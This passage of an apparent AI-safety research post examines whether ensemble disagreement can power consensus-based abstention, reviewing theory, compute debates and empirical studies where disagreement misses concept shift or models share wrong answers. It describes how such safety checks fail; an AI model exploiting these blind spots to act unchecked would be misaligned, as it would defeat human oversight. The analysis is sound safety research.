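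The general result has the same form. With more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels, gradient descent from starting weights $w_0$ ends at

$$w_\infty = P_N w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y,$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs, $y$ holds their labels, and $P_N$ keeps only the part of the starting weights that the data leave undetermined. The ensemble's variance at an input $x$ is $\sigma^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, whereas the Bayesian answer is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$. Young checked the formula with 256 members, 60 weights and 20 examples. Over a wide range of σ the median error was 1.9 percent, and the ensemble's variance matched the Bayesian one only where σ happened to equal τ.

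The theorem counts against ensembles less than Young's presentation suggests. If we take the distribution of starting weights as the prior, as ryan_greenblatt proposed, then σ equals τ by definition and the trained members are exact posterior samples, so the sampling claim is true for linear models. Whether anyone should believe that prior is still an open question, because engineers choose starting weights to make training run smoothly, not to express what they know about the world.

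The factor $(\sigma/\tau)^2$ is also the same at every input, so the ensemble's uncertainty has the wrong scale but still ranks the inputs correctly. A designer could compensate by setting the abstention threshold by trial and error. This works only if our real uncertainty is equally large in every direction the data leave open. Suppose training also leaves a third weight untouched, and we are much less sure of its value than of $w_2$. An ensemble whose starting weights all have the same scale would treat inputs that depend on the third weight the same as inputs that depend on $w_2$, so no single threshold would be right for both.

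Real ensembles fall between the cases covered by Young's two theorems. Their data determine some predictions and leave others open, and engineers stop training before it has fully converged. We can't tell from either theorem how a deep non-linear network's predictions divide between these cases.

### Randomized prior functions

If the problem is that starting weights make an arbitrary prior, the obvious fix is to build in a better one. Young points to one such method, the *randomized prior functions* of Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018). Each ensemble member is the sum of two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and training adjusts the second until the sum fits the data. On inputs like those in the data, the second network cancels the first one's random behaviour. On other inputs the random behaviour remains, and because it differs from member to member, the members disagree.

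In the two-weight example, we would draw the fixed part's weights with standard deviation τ and start the trained part at zero. The ensemble's variance at (0, 1) is then τ², as it should be.

According to Young, the ensemble members become posterior samples if their initial functions come from the prior and the training is *anchored*, meaning that it penalises each member for moving away from its own starting draw. If the labels are noisy, training also needs to add different random noise to each member's labels, or all the members will fit the same noise. Even then, the members' distribution matches the posterior exactly only in simple cases, such as linear models with Gaussian noise.

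For a consensus scheme, the designer must also supply a prior that gives real weight to the true hypothesis. Random networks are easy to draw, but we have no particular reason to expect them to differ in the ways that plausible theories of, say, a drug's side effects differ.

The method also does not prevent the collapse in Theorem 5. If training across many problems rewards one hedged prediction at input 1, the trained network will learn to cancel the fixed network there too, and their sum will approach 0.5 in every member.

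### How much perfect sampling would buy

Suppose each ensemble member really were an independent draw from the right posterior. Let $p$ be the total posterior weight of the hypotheses that predict harm from some action. The chance that an ensemble of $N$ members includes none of these hypotheses is $(1-p)^N$.

If none of N members predicts harm, we can ask how large $p$ might still be. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

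$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}.$$

This is about 45 percent for five members, 26 percent for ten, and 3 percent for a hundred. For larger ensembles it is close to $3/N$. So when a ten-member ensemble unanimously approves an action, hypotheses with a quarter of the posterior weight may still predict disaster. (ryan_greenblatt suggested Hoeffding's inequality for this calculation. It gives looser bounds, 39 percent for ten members and 12 percent for a hundred, because it makes no use of the fact that the members were unanimous.)

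We can also turn the calculation around and ask how many members it takes to catch a hypothesis of a given weight.

| Weight of the hypotheses that predict harm | Chance that ten members include one | Members needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.001% | about 3 million |

Random sampling is an inefficient way to build the set that the α rule selects. The rule takes each policy once, in order of weight, whereas a sampler draws the heavy ones repeatedly. In the first section's worked example, the policies had weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rule kept the first three. A sampler needs 32 draws to have a 95 percent chance of including the third, and on average about 19 of those draws would be the first policy.

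Those 32 draws would also have a 28 percent chance of including the fourth policy, which the rule excludes. That policy gives action *a* zero probability, so including it would raise the chance of a query from 0.6 to 0.9. Whether the ensemble abstains would then depend partly on which policies happened to be drawn.

Ranking hypotheses by probability isn't straightforward for neural networks either. Tiny changes to a network's weights barely alter its behaviour, so the hundred most probable settings of the weights might all produce nearly the same behaviour. A useful list would have to rank different behaviours, and ordinary training gives no way to do that.

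### Do the rare hypotheses matter?

ryan_greenblatt accepted that an ensemble can't detect hypotheses with weights far below 1/N, but thought that other problems would arise first. Consider the hypothesis that an action is harmful whenever a human wouldn't understand what was going on. It fits the data well enough to have a fair amount of weight, and it objects to nearly everything a very capable system might do. An AI that stopped for every hypothesis of that weight or less would hardly ever act. On this view, nobody would want to run the scheme at the thresholds where ensembles fall short.

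Low weights don't always lead to paralysis, because a million hypotheses can differ in detail and still agree that an action is safe. Similarly, any one floor plan is very improbable for a building we know nothing about, but almost all plausible plans include a door. In the travel-agent experiment of Cohen and colleagues, the imitator rarely queried even though α was tiny.

In that experiment, the demonstrator's answers counted as evidence against any overcautious policy, so such a policy couldn't prevent consensus for long. Bengio's proposal may lack this advantage. If the question is whether an action will cause harm that humans can't recognise, asking a human doesn't provide such evidence, and the overcautious hypothesis keeps its weight. The objection is therefore much stronger for judgements of harm than for imitation, where rare hypotheses matter and a consensus scheme can include them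 without being blocked for long.

### The dispute over cost

An ensemble of a hundred networks takes about a hundred times as much compute to train and run as one network. abramdemski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, called a slowdown of this size the least of the problems with consensus. Christiano raised a similar concern in a comment on michaelcohen's post. Efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and a consensus scheme would multiply the compute needed for every prediction by the number of hypotheses it has to consult. Christiano thought this number might be enormous, since it depends on how much weight malign hypotheses have relative to the true one.

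Cohen replied that the comparison was unfair. An idealised learner must already compare hypotheses to find the most probable one, and that search takes most of the computation. Consensus only requires the learner to keep the next most probable hypotheses as well. In practice, too, training a network takes far more computation than running it once.

abramdemski granted the point for the idealised learner but not for deep learning, which never compares a list of hypotheses. Gradient descent holds only one network at a time, so there are no runners-up to remember. We could save earlier versions of the network from the same run, but they would be similar to the final one and mostly worse. That leaves separate training runs, each at full price.

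For ensembles, abramdemski's argument is stronger than Cohen's. Cohen's reply depends on one search producing many hypotheses, but training from new seeds repeats the whole search for each member. Running the ensemble also takes more compute, because although it can stop early when it finds a dissenter, it must consult every member to approve an action under the minimum rule. Reaching the 3 percent bound takes a hundred times the compute, and the bound holds only if the sampling is perfect.

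Some designs need less compute. ryan_greenblatt suggested applying Bayesian methods only to a small component that reads an existing network's internal state and reports on it. This takes little compute for the simplest components, but all the hypotheses then depend on the same underlying network, as they do in other low-compute ensembles whose members share most of their training.

Cohen didn't favour training vast numbers of networks and doubted that it would help much. Cohen argued that a network capable of general intelligence must already be able to come up with diverse hypotheses, so the task is to extract them. abramdemski asked how anyone would then check whether the hypotheses agree. Young's collapse shows why this is hard to check from the outside, because nobody can tell from a hedged answer of 0.5 whether conflicting hypotheses went into it. Cohen presented extracting diverse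 models as a clear and possibly tractable research problem, but didn't offer a method for solving it.

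## Does disagreement rise where the networks are wrong?

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is a useful warning if it occurs on the inputs where acting on the ensemble's answer would be a mistake, even if the members aren't posterior samples. Researchers can test this directly by comparing disagreement with error on inputs whose correct answers they know.

### Early results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed deep ensembles as a measure of uncertainty, found them well *calibrated* on standard tasks, meaning that events given a probability of 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time. They also expected members to disagree more on inputs unlike the training data, because the data constrain their predictions less there. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on deliberately corrupted images. According to *Nothing to Disagree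 About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026), ensembles do comparatively well on such tests, but their estimates still get worse as the corruption increases.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a more exact relation. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data from different random seeds, then counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. If each network is wrong on a fraction ε of the images, the disagreement rate can range from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when their mistakes never overlap. It was close to ε. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, networks that differed in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7 percent of test images and disagreed on 30.7 percent. For networks that differed only in the order of the data, the figures were 33.5 and 30.2 percent.

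This lets engineers estimate a network's error rate without labels, but it is less encouraging for a consensus scheme. On yes-or-no questions, two networks disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if their disagreement rate equals each network's error rate ε, each network shares half its mistakes with the other.

### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal whenever the ensemble is calibrated in a particular sense. The ensemble is a huge number of networks trained from different seeds, each voting for a label. It is calibrated if, for every $q$, among all the cases where a fraction $q$ of the networks votes for some label, that label is correct in a fraction $q$ of them.

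On yes-or-no questions where 80 percent of the networks vote "yes", two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. By calibration, the correct answer is "yes" for 80 percent of these questions, and on those a random network is wrong with probability 0.2. On the other 20 percent it is wrong with probability 0.8. The error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The two rates match because the correct answers are distributed like the votes of one more network. If a fraction $q$ of the networks votes "yes", both rates equal $2q(1-q)$, so they also match over the whole dataset.

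At $q=1$, this condition requires the networks to be right on every input where they are unanimous, so a perfectly calibrated ensemble has no joint failures. Because the theorem assumes this condition, it gives no reason to worry less about joint failure.

The disagreement and error rates can also match without calibration, because they are averages. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found many inputs with more disagreement than error and many with the reverse, which roughly cancel in the average. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the networks are unanimously right on 72, unanimously wrong on 3, and split 80–20 in favour of the right answer on 25. The average network is wrong on 8 percent of the questions (3 + 25 × 0.2), and two random networks disagree on 8 percent (25 × 0.32). An ensemble that abstained whenever its members were split would abstain on 25 questions that a majority vote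 gets right, and would still be wrong on 3 of the 75 it answered.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that an ensemble's calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when an engineer would most want to rely on the result. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

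Jiang and colleagues got some encouraging results under distribution shift. They trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. With networks pre-trained on ImageNet, disagreement stayed close to error in all but three pairings: from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. Nobody could have identified those three in advance without labels.

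### Correct and incorrect answers

Abstention is a decision about one input at a time, so a match between average disagreement and average error isn't enough. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues compared disagreement with error on each input in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023), published in 2024 as *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*. They took both quantities from the ambiguity decomposition, and they call disagreement the variance and ensemble error the squared bias.

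On images that the ensemble classified correctly, the squared bias and the variance were about equal. This held for several network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but only for large networks. For four of these combinations of design and dataset, Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two quantities, and it explained at least 97.7 percent of the variation. On images that the ensemble got wrong, the squared bias was larger than the variance.

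Doubling the disagreement therefore gives a good estimate of the members' average squared error on correctly classified inputs, but an estimate that is too low on misclassified ones. Without the label, we can't tell which kind of input we have.

Strong disagreement is still good evidence that the average prediction is some way from the truth, since the variance rarely exceeds the squared bias. But an ensemble that abstains when its networks disagree acts only when disagreement is weak, and Krogh and Vedelsby's warning still applies in those cases.

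### What an ensemble adds to one network

Members do tend to disagree more on shifted data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether this tells us anything that a single network would not. A single classifier can already express uncertainty by spreading its probability over several labels. If we measure that spread by $U(p)=1-\sum_i p_i^2$, the ensemble's total uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

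$$U(\bar p)=\text{variance between members}+\text{average } U \text{ of the members}.$$

If disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even when the individual members are equally unsure about both. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The shifted images included images from newly collected test sets, pictures of the same categories from another source, and artificially corrupted images. When the members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images. Disagreement rose on shifted images only because the individual members were less sure about them.

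When every member is uncertain, one member's probabilities are enough of a warning. We keep several hypotheses to catch inputs on which they are all confident but contradict one another. In these tests, equally confident members disagreed no more on shifted images than on familiar ones. Exact Bayesian inference did produce higher variance on shifted data after the same adjustment, so Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples.

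An ensemble of four copies of a small network had the same squared-error loss as one wider network, 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on a new test set collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the first set and about 0.77 on the second. Across many architectures, an ensemble was as accurate on shifted data as one would predict for a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data.

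A larger network can't replace an ensemble in a consensus scheme, because the minimum rule needs several predictions to compare. But the result gives us reason to expect less from that comparison. The result is also an average, so disagreement could still add something on a small minority of inputs.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reports favourable results from medicine, where networks outline organs and other structures in scans and retinal photographs. It compares five networks trained from different seeds on all the data with five networks each trained on a different 80 percent of the data. The test, which was close to abstention in practice, was to refer the cases with the most disagreement to a human and measure the error on the rest. Averaged over all possible referral rates, the seed ensembles had slightly less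 error on all three datasets (0.093 against 0.097, 0.044 against 0.046, and 0.055 against 0.057).

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and neither type of ensemble was consistently better under distribution shift. Kirscher and colleagues did not compare the ensembles with a single network, so their results can't be used to answer Abe and colleagues. The study does suggest caution about earlier medical evidence, because seven of the 14 segmentation studies they reviewed used the term "deep ensemble" for networks trained on different subsets of the data.

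### Graph networks that barely disagree

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, May 2026) reports a more extreme version of the problem. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected things, such as roads or the atoms in a molecule. In the common type studied in the paper, each layer updates a node, such as one atom, by combining its data with its neighbours' data.

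The members of five-network ensembles hardly disagreed on any of the eight datasets tested. On classification tasks, the ensembles gave the correct answers less than 1 percent more probability than a single network did, compared with roughly 20 percent in well-known computer-vision studies. On regression tasks, the gain was typically about 5 percent, and most of it came from more accurate point predictions, not better estimates of uncertainty. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results.

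Disagreement didn't become more useful when the task got harder. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on sparsely connected parts of two graphs and tested them on densely connected parts. On one graph, the share of variation the ensemble explained fell from 60 to 36 percent, but its advantage in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3 percent. When the task was to fill in missing traffic speeds on a road network, the ensemble had a log loss of 2.39 (lower is better), compared with 2.51 for a single network. Predicting the same broad distribution for every road did better than both, at 1.37. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method well suited to smooth quantities, reached 0.98 by becoming less certain further from its data. The ensemble's uncertainty was low nearly everywhere and sometimes peaked at the training points.

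The explanation they offer is that these networks favour smooth predictions. Define the *energy* of a set of predictions as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes. Suppose every member fits the training nodes exactly, and the members' average energy is at most ρ. Then the members' variance, summed over all nodes, satisfies

$$V\le\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the training nodes, and λ is larger when the graph connects the other nodes more closely to the training nodes.

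In a row of three nodes with training labels of 0 and 1 at the ends, the smoothest fit gives the middle node 0.5, for an energy of 0.5, and λ is 2. If the members' average energy is 0.52, the variance at the middle node is at most 0.01, so their predictions typically lie within about 0.1 of their average. The bound doesn't depend on the true value at the middle node, so the members would still agree even if that value were 5.

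The bound holds only if the networks' predictions are smooth, which the design encourages but doesn't guarantee. It also can't explain everything, because a Bayesian version of the same type of network did better on the road task, with a log loss of 1.32. But it illustrates how an architectural bias can suppress disagreement without making the members right. Averaging the members' weights into a single network generally made predictions worse, so the members had found different weights that compute nearly the same function.

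### A slippery floor

In most of these studies, the shift changes how the inputs look but not what they mean. For example, a corrupted photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Khan and Šiljak's own experiment, from December 2026, instead changed the rules that determine what happens next.

Khan and Šiljak studied a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of an action so a planner can compare actions before taking any. In the simulated task, Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed vision network converts each camera frame into numerical features. A trainable predictor takes the features of the last three frames, along with the pusher's position, velocity and actions, and predicts the features of the next frame. They trained three such predictors and measured how far their predictions differed. They also trained a separate readout to convert features into block positions,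 so they could compare disagreement with physical error in pixels.

Disagreement tracked error fairly well under familiar conditions. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Given one case from the quarter with the largest errors and one from the rest, disagreement was higher on the worse case 80 percent of the time.

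They then ran 200 pairs of simulations for each of several changes. Both runs in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but the change was introduced partway through one of them. The predictors kept receiving real frames, so they could respond to the change. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
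| Floor becomes slippery, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Pusher starts to grip the block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Unseen shove moves the block 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00 at first, 0.74 two steps later |
| Lighting changes, physics stays the same | No real change | 1.13 |

The alarm threshold was set so that 5 percent of unchanged runs would exceed it, but disagreement exceeded it in only 2 percent of the runs on the slippery floor. Changing the lighting raised disagreement the most, though it was the only change in the table that had no effect on the block.

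The first figure for the shove is not a fair test, because no predictor could have known about the shove before it appeared in a frame. The slippery floor is a better test. Disagreement fell there, even though it usually rises when the block moves more, and a sliding block moves more. The fall was larger when Khan and Šiljak compared only steps on which the block had moved by similar amounts, with disagreement down to 0.55 of its normal value in one group.

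### Why the predictors missed it

The predictors' inputs contained evidence of the change. A small classifier given the same three frames of features could rank a random pair of runs, one slippery and one normal, correctly 77 percent of the time. To test what the predictors used, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3 percent, even though the block was sliding. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by 6 to 65 percent. The predictions depended on what the earlier frames contained, but hardly at all on how the block had moved between them.

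The reason lies in the training data, where the friction never changed and the block moved only when the pusher touched it. The current frame and the action were almost enough to predict the next frame, so learning to use the block's motion would have improved the predictions little. All three predictors ignored the motion, so none represented the possibility that the floor had changed, and that possibility was not a source of disagreement among them.

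Khan and Šiljak conclude that more diverse members would not fix this. That follows if all the members ignore motion, because comparing their predictions can't recover information that none of them uses. It doesn't follow if the members have different designs or training data, because some of them might then use motion. Khan and Šiljak did not test such an ensemble, but they suggest trying different encoders and randomized priors next.

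The experiment was also limited to one simulated task and three networks, each trained for only about 5 percent as many steps as the published model. Their prediction error on held-out data was more than twice the published model's. Disagreement usually shrinks with training, so the alarm rates in particular might differ for a well-trained ensemble. The comparisons are more robust because each one is a ratio between two runs of the same ensemble, and every pair of members gave the same qualitative result. The published model was also insensitive to the block's motion, but a single network can't show how the members of a well-trained ensemble would disagree.

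### Predictions many steps ahead

A planner usually has to predict more than one step ahead, so it feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a *rollout*. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. Disagreement and error both grew throughout the rollout, so pooling all the steps makes the relation look stronger than it is. The step number alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did.

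In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different failure in Dreamer, a widely used type of world model with a memory. They trained five models on each of four simulated movement tasks. For each model, they trained five extra networks to predict its next internal state and used disagreement among these networks to measure uncertainty. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states.

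In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon dropped to the level seen from familiar states. Meanwhile, the predicted body positions kept moving further from those the simulator produced for the same actions. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, meaning that the model's predicted states drift towards regions that were common in training, where the members agree. Those regions also seemed to correspond to successful behaviour, and the model systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave. A planner that treated low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore have rated predictions as most reliable when they were wrong and overestimated the reward.

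The evidence for the attractor itself comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, and Berger and colleagues present the attractor as an observation, not a firm conclusion. Khan and Šiljak did not see it in their model. Berger and colleagues also used disagreement to select the unfamiliar starting states, so their experiment couldn't have revealed unfamiliar states on which the members agreed from the start.

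In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) reports mixed results on a simulated running cheetah. One test used five predictors built on a fixed vision network, much like Khan and Šiljak's. When a policy trained for the task produced the states and actions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. With random states and actions, which were further from the training data, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero.

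Disagreement was a better guide to error in two other types of world model, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 over a range of familiar and less familiar situations. Vakalis also tried adding a score for distance from the training data. The same formula slightly improved the ranking for the first type of model but slightly worsened it for the other two. So disagreement can still be useful away from the training data in some architectures, but a designer can't assume that a correction developed on one will work on another.

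### Difficulty and novelty

These results make more sense if we separate two possible uses of a warning signal. One is to rank familiar inputs by *difficulty*, meaning how likely the system is to get them wrong under the conditions it was trained for. The other is to detect *novelty*, meaning a change in the world that makes past performance a poor guide.

Disagreement is often good at the first job, and the evidence includes Jiang and colleagues' equality, the medical referral results and the one-step correlation of 0.56. It is much less reliable at the second, where its performance depends on what has changed. Khan and Šiljak distinguish a change in the inputs (*covariate shift*) from a change in the rule that connects inputs to outcomes (*concept shift*). The lighting change was a covariate shift and raised disagreement. The slippery floor was mainly a concept shift and lowered it. Standard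 benchmarks for uncertainty under shift use corrupted images or data from new cities, seasons and kinds of text, all of which change the inputs. An ensemble can therefore do well on them without being able to detect a change in the rule.

Some rule changes are impossible to detect in advance. For example, no predictor can tell that the floor has become slippery if it looks the same and nothing has moved yet. The ensemble's failure is more serious because the frames its members received already showed the block sliding.

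Abstention can use disagreement to detect either difficult inputs or novel ones. A hospital that refers its hardest scans to a radiologist needs to detect difficulty, and a decent ranking will reduce its average error as long as the scans keep resembling the training data. A consensus scheme used for safety needs to detect novelty, because it is supposed to prevent a single irreversible mistake in a situation that past data don't cover. Low average error on familiar cases doesn't ensure that it will.

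Khan and Šiljak suggest relying instead on *surprise*, the gap between the predicted next frame and the actual one. Surprise doubled on the slippery floor, and it flagged 85 percent of the runs with the 80-pixel shove. But it can only be measured after the action, so it can only prevent mistakes after the first.

Consensus among hypotheses could in principle stop the first one if the kept policies include one that slows down when the block starts to slide and one that doesn't. An ensemble does the same only if at least one seed produces each policy. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, all three training runs produced predictors that ignored the sliding.

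## How often do separately trained networks make the same mistake?

Khan and Šiljak saw three networks fail together on one task. A simple count of how often networks agree is a poor measure of how common such failures are, since accurate networks agree mostly because they are right.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two image classifiers each label 90 percent of 1,000 images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 810 images and both wrong on about 10. They would be right or wrong together on about 82 percent of the images, even though they shared no weakness.

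*Error consistency* corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. If the classifiers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the match expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and the error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

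where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs, and a κ of 0 means that their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts.

If our two classifiers are both wrong on 60 images, each is wrong alone on another 40, and both are right on the remaining 860. They are therefore both right or both wrong on 92 percent of images. Independent errors would give 82 percent, so κ is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. When one classifier is wrong, the other is wrong 60 percent of the time, rather than the 10 percent expected if their errors were independent.

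Correcting for chance can greatly change how similar networks appear. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers with an average accuracy of about 76 percent. The results of two classifiers matched on 85 percent of images on average, against 62 percent expected by chance. They also compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks with an average accuracy of 96.8 percent, whose results matched on 97.5 percent of images. The CIFAR-10 networks look much more alike before the correction, but κ works out at about 0.6 for both groups.

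### The same inputs or the same answer

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer each network gives. This makes no difference on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers must be the same, but it matters a great deal to a consensus scheme when there are more options. Suppose our two classifiers give the same wrong label to 45 of the 60 images they both get wrong, and different wrong labels to the other 15. An ensemble that abstains when its members disagree will abstain on those 15 and act on the wrong label for the 45. If the classifiers had given different wrong labels to all 60, the ensemble would have abstained on all of them, and κ would still be 0.56.

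A high κ shows that networks tend to get the same inputs wrong, but the consensus rule misses an error only when they also give the same wrong answer. Most of the older research measured how often networks get the same inputs wrong.

### Image classifiers

Mania and colleagues asked why researchers could test new classifiers on the same images for years without overestimating their progress. Part of their answer was that the classifiers were so similar. All 66 were right on 27.8 percent of the test images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7 percent. If mistakes were independent, even five classifiers of average accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than 0.1 percent. But ImageNet has a thousand labels, so the classifiers may have chosen different wrong labels for the same image.

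Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 standard networks on ordinary photographs and on stranger pictures, such as line drawings and objects covered in another object's texture. The highest κ they found was 0.793, between two networks with very different depths (18 and 121 layers) and wiring. On the texture pictures, κ was 0.71 between a standard network and one modelled on the brain, 0.33 between two people, and only 0.07 between the standard network and a person. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ensembles of such networks might help less than one would like. The low κ between network and person is more encouraging for abstention, since deferring to a human helps most when the human's mistakes are unrelated to the networks'.

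### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on how often models give the same wrong answer. The researchers collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

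| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Networks can easily make the same mistake more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone who only partly understands the question. But a consensus rule still fails when the networks agree on a tempting wrong option, just as it does when they agree on any other wrong option.

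Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. Two models from the same company were 2 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer on Helm and 7 points more likely on HuggingFace, where a shared architecture added 8 points. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers. When two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they still chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

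*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for models' tendency to favour some answer letters over others. That tendency alone would make their wrong answers coincide more often than random choice would. Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50 to 71 percent of the time, against the 27 to 38 percent expected from their letter preferences. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and the 50 percent match could be due to chance. Some of the official answers may also be wrong.

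Models' mistakes seem at first to be even more alike in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, older models from three companies, for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") from each forecast, then correlated these errors between models. The three correlations were between 0.74 and 0.82. They barely changed when Spiro removed the 27 percent of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

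These correlations overstate how much the models share mistakes, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters each predict coin tosses by saying 0.4 or 0.6 at random, their mistakes are independent, but their errors on this measure have a correlation of 0.96 because almost all the variation in each error comes from the coin. Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and errors correlated at about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. Each error is the distance from one human rating, so any quirk in that rating counts as a mistake shared by both models.

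The three forecasting models shared substantial errors. The headline correlations don't measure these, so the ambiguity decomposition gives a fairer reading of the data. Spiro's published figures imply that disagreement made up only about 15 percent of the models' average squared error, so averaging their forecasts would have reduced that error from 0.175 to about 0.15. The site's human forecasters had an error of 0.084 on the same questions, so a good part of the remaining error was avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news while the questions were open. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

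### How much a second model catches

The amount of shared error depends on how accurate the models are as well as on how correlated their mistakes are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then both accept it with probability

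$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models accept 10 and 5 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5 percent. The less accurate model then rejects only about half of the false claims that the better model accepts.

The tests covered 15 openly available models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. Each model's verdict was read both from the probability it gave to "yes" and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. With the probes, two models accepted the same false claims about 9 percent of the time, and disagreement exposed about 40 percent of the better probe's errors. With the models' own answers, at a matched rate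 of acceptance, two models accepted the same false claims 13 to 15 percent of the time. The probes did better because they were more accurate; their errors were no less correlated.

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared error rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared error in these data, and the rate of shared error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. A designer choosing a second model would therefore do better to look for accuracy than for a different family.

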